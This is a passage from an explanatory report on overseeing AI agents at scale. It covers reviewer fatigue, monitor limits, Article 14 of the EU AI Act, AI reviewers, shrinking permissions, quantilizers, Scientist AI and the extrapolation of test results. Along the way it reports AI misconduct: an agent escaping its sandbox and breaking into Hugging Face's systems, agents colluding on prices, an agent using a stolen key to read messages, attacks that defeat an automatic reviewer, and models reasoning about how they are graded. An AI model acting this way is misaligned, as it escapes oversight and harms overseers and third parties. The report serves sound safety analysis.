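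The laboratory also had a quick check for another task, in which agents classified leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines plotting their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. A glance at the plot can reveal that the data is wrong. A delivery company could similarly check that the parcels leaving its warehouses match those on trucks and those delivered. Such checks can let review time grow more slowly than the work, but they can miss errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

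### Does supervising wear down the supervisor's skills?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. A machine that handles the routine cases leaves its operator the hardest ones but takes away the practice needed to handle them. For example, a dispatcher who no longer plans routes would be less prepared to step in when a storm closes half the roads and the AI's plan makes no sense.

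Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more output like that, which makes the next review more superficial. The upper link would then weaken both because people check less and because the AI gets better at passing their checks.

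The evidence for a long-term loss of skill is mostly indirect, coming from older kinds of automation, people's own accounts, and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. No study that Mitchell and colleagues discuss follows the same supervisors of agents over several years. Anthropic's experiment shows a decline within a session, which might reverse after a night's sleep, and the company's usage data suggests that people learn some things about supervision with practice. Critics say people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

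Companies can take precautions without settling this dispute. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular work without AI, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This lets a company find out how good its oversight is before a real error gets through. However, all of these measures take time. For example, a dispatcher who plans routes by hand one day a week can supervise a fifth fewer agents.

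### Questions the record can't answer

Some questions would remain open even if supervisors had unlimited time to read. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's record as everything the system can read, including its inputs, outputs and logs. If two situations leave the same record but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. Someone or something has to bring in information from outside the record, at a point that Li and colleagues call an *anchor*.

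One of their examples is a reference in a scientific paper. An invented reference can look just like a real one, so a checker has to search the literature. The driver who scans a parcel at the customer's address and then keeps it creates the same problem for the delivery company. The company's database has the same record either way, so the company finds out only when it hears from the customer.

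The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such situations can occur, which Li and colleagues say has to be established for each use. It doesn't apply to the agent that measured a single fly, because that agent's steps could be inspected. The proof also rules out only a monitor that is never wrong. A company can often accept a monitor that is right 99% of the time, though it needs outside information to check that accuracy.

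The missing information does not have to come from a person. A library catalogue can confirm a reference, and a camera can confirm a delivery. Li and colleagues accept this and say that people can automate much of the checking. They still call human judgement indispensable, because people must authorise the goals of an AI that serves human purposes. That claim is close to true by definition, and it does not show how much people need to check.

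A second proof matters less in practice. No algorithm can decide for every possible system whether it will keep its goal forever, because a system could be built to simulate another program and change its goal if that program ever stops. But a company needs assurance only for a limited period, so it can check the agent along the way. Li and colleagues set the gap between checks by how often the agent fails. If the agent fails at the constant rate implied by a 27-hour time horizon, a company that wants nine in ten unchecked stretches to be free of errors has to check after each stretch of work that would take a human four hours. If the agent does that much in one hour and a check takes 20 minutes, one person can supervise four agents. The relevant time in the fan-out formula is therefore how long an agent stays reliable enough for the company's purposes, which can be much shorter than how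 long it can keep going.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

According to Li and colleagues' summary, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and guard against trusting it too much. Overseers must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what the system produces.

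These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields for stand-alone systems, so an AI that screens job applications from drivers would probably fall under Article 14, while one that only plans routes might not.

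Whether a company can comply at high volume depends on what "effectively" means. Suppose the AI screens 10,000 applications a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 21 full-time employees, but none of the listed duties is to approve every decision. If the AI wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. One person can review that sample in 25 hours, and the company could then stop the system and correct it. But the sample would contain only about three of the 100 mistakes, so most of the wrongly rejected applicants would get no help unless the company rechecked the other decisions.

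Sampling also depends on reviewers recognising mistakes when they see them. If they did so only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of finding a mistake in the sample would drop from 95% to about a third. One person can stop 300 agents with a button as easily as one, but can't watch 300 as closely to know when to press it. According to Data Protection Report, the delay should give the EU's standards committee time to publish rules on how providers can comply. Those rules could require companies to measure how many errors their overseers catch, which would be better evidence of effective oversight than proof that an overseer was present.

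### Letting AI do the reviewing

The obvious way to review more work is to have other AIs do it. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only six that it let through, so adding them to the automatic reviewer would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. For routine approvals, a person who clicks through requests after an AI has checked them adds almost no protection.

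The results from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An automatic reviewer still makes mistakes, and a large enough operation will run into them. Suppose one in 10,000 actions is dangerous. The 300 agents in the opening example would attempt one about every three hours and twenty minutes, and a reviewer that misses 11% would let one through about every 30 hours. Deliberate attacks may succeed more or less often. When the safety company Apollo Research built attacks to defeat Anthropic's reviewer, the reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The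 reviewer is also another AI that people have to control, at the upper link. It may be weaker than the agents it checks or share their blind spots, and it can't settle a question if the record lacks the necessary information.

AI review changes what people do more than it removes the need for them. Suppose it settles nine out of ten cases, so that an agent needs a person every 300 minutes instead of every 30. At five minutes per case, one person could supervise 61 agents. But the remaining cases will tend to be the difficult ones. If they take 20 minutes each, one person could supervise only 16 agents, and would no longer get practice from the easy cases.

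People can also spend their time on the decisions they seem to pay more attention to. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for single actions, but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. These rejections show that people engage with a plan in a way they don't with one more command in a long series, though some are surely matters of taste. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A delivery company could have people approve its AI's plans, decide on irreversible actions, authorise changes of goal, and test the AI reviewer with planted errors.

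Many developers also want limits on the agents themselves. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

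## Does limiting an AI's scope keep it controllable?

A *bounded-scope system* is an AI that people have deliberately limited in its tasks, permissions or strength of optimisation. Some researchers go further and propose an AI that pursues no goals. These limits mainly protect the upper link, because they reduce what people have to oversee and how much damage a mistake can do. They can also weaken the lower link, by Ashby's law, because they leave the AI fewer responses.

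### Many narrow services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that a very capable AI would be a single agent with open-ended goals. His alternative, *comprehensive AI services*, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. The collection is comprehensive because some of its services develop new services on request. Separate services could also design chips, choose training methods and run tests, so AI could improve quickly without any system having to rewrite itself.

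An AI can have broad knowledge and still be limited to a bounded task. Translation requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, but a translation system uses it only to turn one text into another. Many worries about advanced AI concern *instrumental goals*, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any long-term aim. Drexler argued that such goals arise from aims that concern the indefinite future, not from intelligence itself. If a service has two seconds to translate a customs form, spending them on trying to acquire more computing power would only make it do the job worse.

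Under this model, the delivery company would divide logistics among several AI services instead of using one AI. One service would forecast demand, another would propose routes, a third would criticise those routes, and a fourth would predict whether the managers would approve them. An employee would then decide. She could also ask two competing services for route plans and compare them, which she can't do with the parts of a single agent.

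Connected services may still act as one agent. Suppose the company writes a short program that sends each day's delivery results to the forecasting service, passes the forecast to the route planner, and books whatever the planner proposes. Each service still does a bounded task, but the whole system now pursues punctual deliveries indefinitely and adjusts its actions when something gets in the way. An inspector who checked each service separately wouldn't find that goal, because it comes from how the program connects them.

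Drexler thought the case for treating any such collection as one agent was very weak. Services can compete, and a fixed function, which turns inputs into outputs and never changes, can't negotiate with another system or adapt to its aims. He also accepted that people could combine services into a fully general agent, that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, and that the conditions for avoiding this needed more study. His argument works well for fixed functions but less well for today's AI agents, which keep notes and exchange messages. In Anthropic's experiment, such agents agreed on minimum prices as soon as they had a private channel.

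Limiting an AI's task also doesn't necessarily limit how the AI pursues it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from July 2026 in which an agent had to solve a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks and had weakened its tendency to refuse them. The agent escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and, while looking for solutions, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. DeBardeleben points out that, on the available evidence, the agent was still working on the assigned exercises after it escaped. A company that limits an AI's task therefore also has to limit what the AI can do to complete it.

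### Permissions that can only shrink

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose such limits for chains of agents. When an agent delegates part of its task, it may pass on only the permissions that this part needs, and never more than it has itself. If $P_0$ is the set of actions that people allow the AI at the top, and $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on are the sets at the levels below, then

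$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \dots$$

The logistics AI might have access to every contract and a large budget. It lets a regional agent read the contracts for the north and spend $10,000. The regional agent lets a booking agent read one contract and pay one carrier. If someone tricks the booking agent, the damage is limited to that contract and that payment. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend granting permission for particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, instead of for a whole tool. For high-stakes work, permissions should expire when the task ends. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should withdraw permissions along the whole chain.

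Control through shrinking permissions doesn't weaken with distance from the top, unlike control in Williamson's model. An order loses content when a subordinate misunderstands it, but software can refuse a payment at the tenth level as reliably as at the second, regardless of what the agent there has understood. The AI can therefore depend on shrinking permissions to limit what its subordinates do, but not to make them do the right thing.

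The rule restricts which actions an agent can take, but not how many agents can take them. If 300 agents may each spend $1,000, together they can spend $300,000 without any agent breaking its limit. To cap the total, the company needs a shared budget that every payment reduces. The rule also leaves the AI at the top with everything in $P_0$, so the upper link depends on how much people put into that set.

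DeBardeleben suggests that how far we trust a system should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. An assistant that only reads and summarises logs needs few controls. An agent that can alter a scientific simulation and submit jobs to a supercomputer needs many more, even if it did just as well in tests. DeBardeleben's reason is that an employee knows beforehand that misusing authority may end their career, whereas an AI has no career to lose. Punishing the company afterwards doesn't deter the AI when it acts, so the controls have to be in place by then. On the same principle, $P_0$ could leave out any conditions in which nobody has tested the AI.

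A low error rate isn't enough when a single mistake can be very expensive. Suppose an AI corrects addresses with a 5% error rate, and each mistake costs $2 to fix. The expected loss is 10 cents per address. If the AI signs contracts with an error rate of only 0.1%, but a bad contract costs $500,000, the expected loss is $500 per contract. The error rate is 50 times lower, but the expected loss is 5,000 times higher. Tomašev and colleagues would similarly let a system retry a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but would require it to stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

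The main difficulty is that an agent may need permission to take actions that can also cause harm. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the required precision, add artificial damping or drop a diagnostic check. Any of these might make the job finish while hiding evidence that the physics is wrong, but an agent without access to the settings couldn't repair anything. An attacker can also trick a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds, which security researchers call the *confused deputy problem*.

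Finer permissions can help. The scientists could let the agent change the damping but not the diagnostics. DeBardeleben also recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor. But someone has to foresee which settings matter. Each restriction also means the agent has to ask for exceptions more often, and those requests go to reviewers who may be as tired as the ones who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

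Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. The environment OpenAI built around its agent limited the agent's authority, but the agent found a previously unknown flaw in it. More capable agents will probably find more such flaws.

### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

An AI may also find a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid, especially if it looks for whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure of success. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a way to limit this search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea, the *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human planner might take, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks at random from the best fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely each action ordinarily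 is. It imitates the planner when $q=1$ and, as $q$ approaches 0, becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the planner might have taken.

The bound on harm takes only a few steps to derive. Let $D(a)$ be the ordinary probability of action $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer drops all actions outside the top fraction $q$ and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Scaling up a total of $q$ to 1 means multiplying by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

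$$Q(a)\;\le\;\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If $C(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, the expected harm is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a).$$

The sum on the right is the expected harm from ordinary behaviour, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that. If $q=0.01$ and ordinary behaviour has a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most $100 \times 1/10{,}000$, or 1%.

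Suppose a human planner would be equally likely to choose any of 10,000 route plans, one of which sends heavy trucks over a weak bridge. Plans are scored only on speed, and the bridge route is the fastest, so a maximiser always picks it. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it takes the bridge 1% of the time, which is the most the bound allows. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives a plain account of Taylor's main theorem, which is that if all you know about the harm is that ordinary behaviour causes little of it on average, no method can score higher than a quantilizer under the same worst-case limit on expected harm.

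The guarantee weakens quickly when a task has several steps. If the AI chooses two actions separately, each choice can multiply a probability by 100, so a pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as usual. If the ordinary risk is 1 in 10,000, the bound is then 100%, which rules out nothing. For example, suppose a bridge collapses only if the planner chooses the heaviest truck and then the bridge route. A human planner who makes each choice independently one time in 100 makes both once in 10,000 trips. If each choice has the highest score at its own step, the quantilizer makes both every time.

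The table shows how quickly the multiplier grows and how little the AI could select at each step if people wanted to keep the overall multiplier at 100.

| Steps chosen separately | Multiplier when picking from the best 1% at each step | Fraction per step that keeps the overall multiplier at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | best 1% |
| 2 | 10,000 | best 10% |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | best 63% |
| 100 | $10^{200}$ | best 95% |

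An AI that picks from the best 95% of ordinary actions barely differs from one that imitates people. An AI could instead rank whole plans and pick from the best 1%, which keeps the multiplier at 100 however long the plan is. But it would have to predict the results of the entire plan in advance, and couldn't choose again when something unexpected happened.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps by replacing the unknown harm with an unknown penalty in the reward, which generalises the assumption that harms are independent. If the harms at different steps add up, and each step has an ordinary risk of 1 in 10,000 whatever came before, the bound for two steps is 2% instead of 100%. The harms in the truck and bridge example don't add up this way, because neither choice does any harm without the other.

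Even for a single step, the bound is useful only if the ordinary behaviour it starts from is known to be low-risk. If the company expands to a country where it has never operated, nobody knows whether the ordinary risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and at 1 in 50 the bound again rules out nothing.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens when the score leaves out good effects as well as bad ones. Carey split true performance into the score $U$ and a hidden part, and assumed that ordinary behaviour loses at most $k$ from the hidden part on average. If the hidden part can add at most $c$ to the performance of any action, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

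$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]\;-\;\frac{k}{q}\;-\;\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $q=0.01$, the guarantee drops by 100 points for every point of $k$ and by 99 for every point of $c$. Unscored benefits weaken the guarantee because they can hide unscored harms in the average. A planner may look harmless on average because many of his trips do some unrecorded good while a few do serious damage. The quantilizer may select those few. If unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

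Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. A car got points for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward instead of moving, and a pinball player could collect points endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary maximisers exploited all three scores, and quantilizers beat them on true performance in every task. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizers outperformed the baselines, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at $q=0.01$. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which there was a theoretical guarantee. The theorem didn't strictly apply to Carey's quantilizers, because they learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the ideal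 method.

An older objection is that an AI content with a good result might still build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to get such a result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do it. That reply is weaker today than it was in 2015, because companies now routinely delegate work to AI agents trained to score highly.

It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern AI model, and one participant in a discussion published by Forethought calls training one an open problem. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that developers do something related when they penalise a model during training for drifting from an earlier version. But the usual penalty measures average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits the change in every action's probability. Suppose the earlier version would take some action once in 10 billion times. A new version that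 takes it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has drifted by only about 2 on the usual scale. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ can drift by as much as 4.6 on that scale, but it would take the action at most once in 100 million times.

### An AI that predicts but pursues no goals

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed a more basic limit, which they called *Scientist AI*. This system would estimate how likely things are and explain why, without trying to bring anything about. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio questions whether it is wise to keep imitating human intelligence, including its biases and its capacity for deception, as AI approaches human abilities. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. They want to make the AI as intelligent as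 possible while restricting its goals and means of acting.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. Before training, software rewrites most of the data as records of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The AI learns that the company made the statement on a certain date, and must separately estimate whether the product is safe. It can therefore learn from human writing by explaining it, with less pressure to adopt the writers' aims.

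Training also never rewards the AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, for what happens after people receive its predictions, a property they call *consequence invariance*. A model rewarded for pleasing the delivery company's managers might learn to forecast punctual deliveries. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so it gets no reward for influencing anyone.

The Predictor can also act as a guardrail for other AIs. When an agent proposes to install a software update, for example, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without it. If the update would raise the risk of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would increase about tenfold, and their natural logarithm would increase by 2.3. A system that allows a maximum increase of 1 in the logarithm would block the update. Even a low threshold lets risk accumulate. A threshold of 0.1 lets an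 action raise the risk from 0.1% to about 0.11%, and 10,000 such actions would cause about one additional failure on average.

The main result of 2026 is a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

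$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor}\;\le\;C\times R.$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Like the quantilizer's bound, this one multiplies a small initial risk by a limit on how much selection can increase it. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many false predictions that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They expect $C$ to stay small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations are based on arguments rather than measurements, so the theorem doesn't yet give a probability for any real system. The paper specifies what the rewriting software must achieve but doesn't provide the software.

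*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several interacting Predictors. It also doesn't establish that the training data contains enough information to recognise a hazard, which becomes more doubtful as an AI works in unfamiliar situations.

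Someone can also turn predictions into plans. The delivery company could have a program generate 1,000 possible plans, use the Predictor to estimate how many parcels each would deliver on time, and carry out the plan with the highest estimate. If the program did this every morning, it would be an agent, even though the Predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees neither prevent this nor cover agents built on the Predictor.

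Such a program can also make unintentional errors more harmful. Suppose all 1,000 plans are equally good, and the Predictor's estimates are typically off by 2 percentage points, with independent and normally distributed errors. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 6.5 points better than it is, because the program has selected the largest overestimate. When the estimates are of harm, the program will tend to select plans whose dangers the Predictor has underestimated. Choosing at random from the best 10% of plans, as a quantilizer would, reduces this problem but gives up some of the benefit of searching.

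Bengio and colleagues would put any goal-seeking into separate code and have the Predictor check each proposed action. This has an advantage over an ordinary agent, because people can read and change the rule the code uses to choose actions. But even a simple program can choose plans too complicated for its owners to understand. If the same Predictor both rates the plans and checks them for harm, a danger it misses when rating a plan will probably get past the check too.

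### Will people choose the limited AI?

A *tool AI* only provides information, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that such limited systems will lose in competition with agents, for two reasons. An agent can act without waiting for a person. It can also learn better, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. If so, taking away an AI's agency also makes it worse at prediction.

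The delivery company would feel the first disadvantage immediately. If its AI can only recommend new routes when there is an accident, its trucks may sit in traffic while the dispatcher reads the recommendation, and a competitor's trucks will already have taken another road. The second disadvantage would affect a Scientist AI in particular. Under Bengio and colleagues' rules, observations of what happened after a prediction can be used only as data for a later training run, whereas an agent can test an idea and adjust the same afternoon.

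Drexler agreed that competition would push people to hand over tactical decisions, in which seconds matter. But he saw little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, such as whether to enter a new country, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. He also thought that a general agent would offer nothing that a full set of services couldn't.

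So far, practice fits Drexler's distinction better than his doubts about the value of agents. Companies use agents widely, but Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual actions, which suggests that they keep the larger decisions for themselves. They could hand those decisions over if the AI's plans become so good that rejecting them is usually a mistake. Some people also don't want to make the strategic decisions. For example, an investor who wants an AI to earn money unsupervised gains little from services that keep needing instructions.

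Competition threatens a limited AI less if it works alongside agents instead of replacing them. LawZero presents Scientist AI partly as a guardrail for other companies' systems, and in that role it only has to be useful enough to justify the delay it causes. LawZero is also researching how to extend Scientist AI into agents, which fits Branwen's view that people will want agents.

### Between driving a car and governing society

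Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car, according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He made the distinction in November 2026, during a public argument about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He also said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

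The two ends of that range are clear, but much of what an AI with wide scope would do lies in between. A single self-driving car completes a task. If one AI model drives a million cars in the same city, its choice of routes determines which streets are quiet, which shops get passing customers and how long ambulances wait. A city council would normally decide these matters. No car governs anything, and each trip ends at its destination, so a rule that examined one task at a time would allow every trip.

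One possible way to limit an AI's scope is to restrict it to certain stages of a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An AI could predict congestion and recommend a toll, the council could decide whether to adopt it, and the AI could then collect the money. This keeps the decision with people only if they sometimes reject the recommendation. If the council approved nearly every proposal without a close look, the AI would mostly be making the decision.

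Drexler's distinction would leave steering to the AI and transport policy to the council. But many small decisions can settle a large one. An AI that may sign only one-year leases can sign 200 of them in the same region, and the company has then entered that market even if its board never discussed doing so. A limit on the total, such as a maximum number of leases per region, would return that decision to the board.

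DeBardeleben's principle suggests that an AI has moved from doing a task to governing when people could no longer resume making the decisions themselves without unacceptable harm. This can happen without any change to the AI's tasks or permissions. While the delivery company still employs dispatchers who know the roads, it can switch off its AI and plan routes by hand, though slowly. A few years after the last dispatcher leaves, it may no longer be able to. The company could check by running its logistics without the AI for a day each year, starting while the dispatchers are still there.

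## How far do test results hold outside the tested range?

A day without the AI tests whether the company could cope on its own. The company also has to test the AI before giving it more to do, but it can do so only under some conditions. A system's *tested range* is the set of conditions in which someone has measured its behaviour. The company needs to know what it can infer from those measurements about a larger job.

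### What a clean record can show

Suppose the AI books 3,000 shipments in a trial and none goes wrong. If each booking fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean trial is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of it satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

If an AI makes 3,000 bookings in a test without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of clean bookings. An AI that makes a million bookings a day could still get about 1,000 of them wrong every day without contradicting the test. To show with the same confidence that the AI makes at most one mistake a day on average, the company would need about three million clean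 bookings.

Repeating a test on the same kind of shipment provides less evidence than testing a new kind. If the 3,000 bookings were 30 repeats each of 100 kinds of shipment, and the AI either always or never fails on a given kind, the trial contains only 100 independent observations. The AI could then fail every time on up to 3% of all kinds of shipment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger test of this type, mainly of the upper link. OpenAI simulated how Astra would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automatic monitor flagged 34 responses (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. The monitor flagged no responses at its highest level, which covers actions that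 are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with up to 55 such actions per million tasks, or more if the monitor would have missed some.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a test with no failures by measuring each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so it will almost certainly look safe in one attempt.

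The forecast depends on the riskiest prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from a fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% reach at least 1 in $10^6$, and the riskiest 0.1% reach at least 1 in $10^4$. The exponent has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in $n$. If it keeps dropping by a third, the forecast is as follows.

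| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that about one of them reaches |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. They used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time.

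The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of those errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no job description in the test had raised that probability above half. These cases matter most because, without the forecast, a developer would have seen nothing wrong. However, choosing an answer from a list is very different from acting on a real system.

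The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. They point out that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may use it in new settings once they see what it can do. A delivery company could therefore use a trial in the north to forecast a full year of shipments there, but not shipments in a country where customs officers ask different questions.

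Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from records of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays earlier conversations with a new model in place of the old one. OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agents are the hardest case, because a realistic replay also needs the files, accounts and networks that the agent acts on. For the Astra simulation, OpenAI had another model imitate these. A judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

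A replay still contains only tasks that people gave to earlier models. If the delivery company's old AI only planned routes and the new one is good enough to negotiate with carriers, the old conversations contain no negotiations to replay.

### Skilled at the wrong goal

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 how a well-tested system can fail when conditions change. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

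The agent controlled its character as well as ever, so the lower link held and the upper link failed. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same behaviour on the original levels, so even a million clean runs there are no evidence for one goal over the other. The rule of three still applies, but only to levels with the coin at the end. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting the coin in other places during training, provided they realise that its position matters.

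Language models may learn a similar substitute, doing whatever the grader rewards. This matches good behaviour as long as the grader notices everything. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied how often models reason about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls *metagaming*. One stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 came before any safety training and contained no alignment tasks. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning didn't explain the rise, since metagaming also increased where reasoning length stayed about the same.

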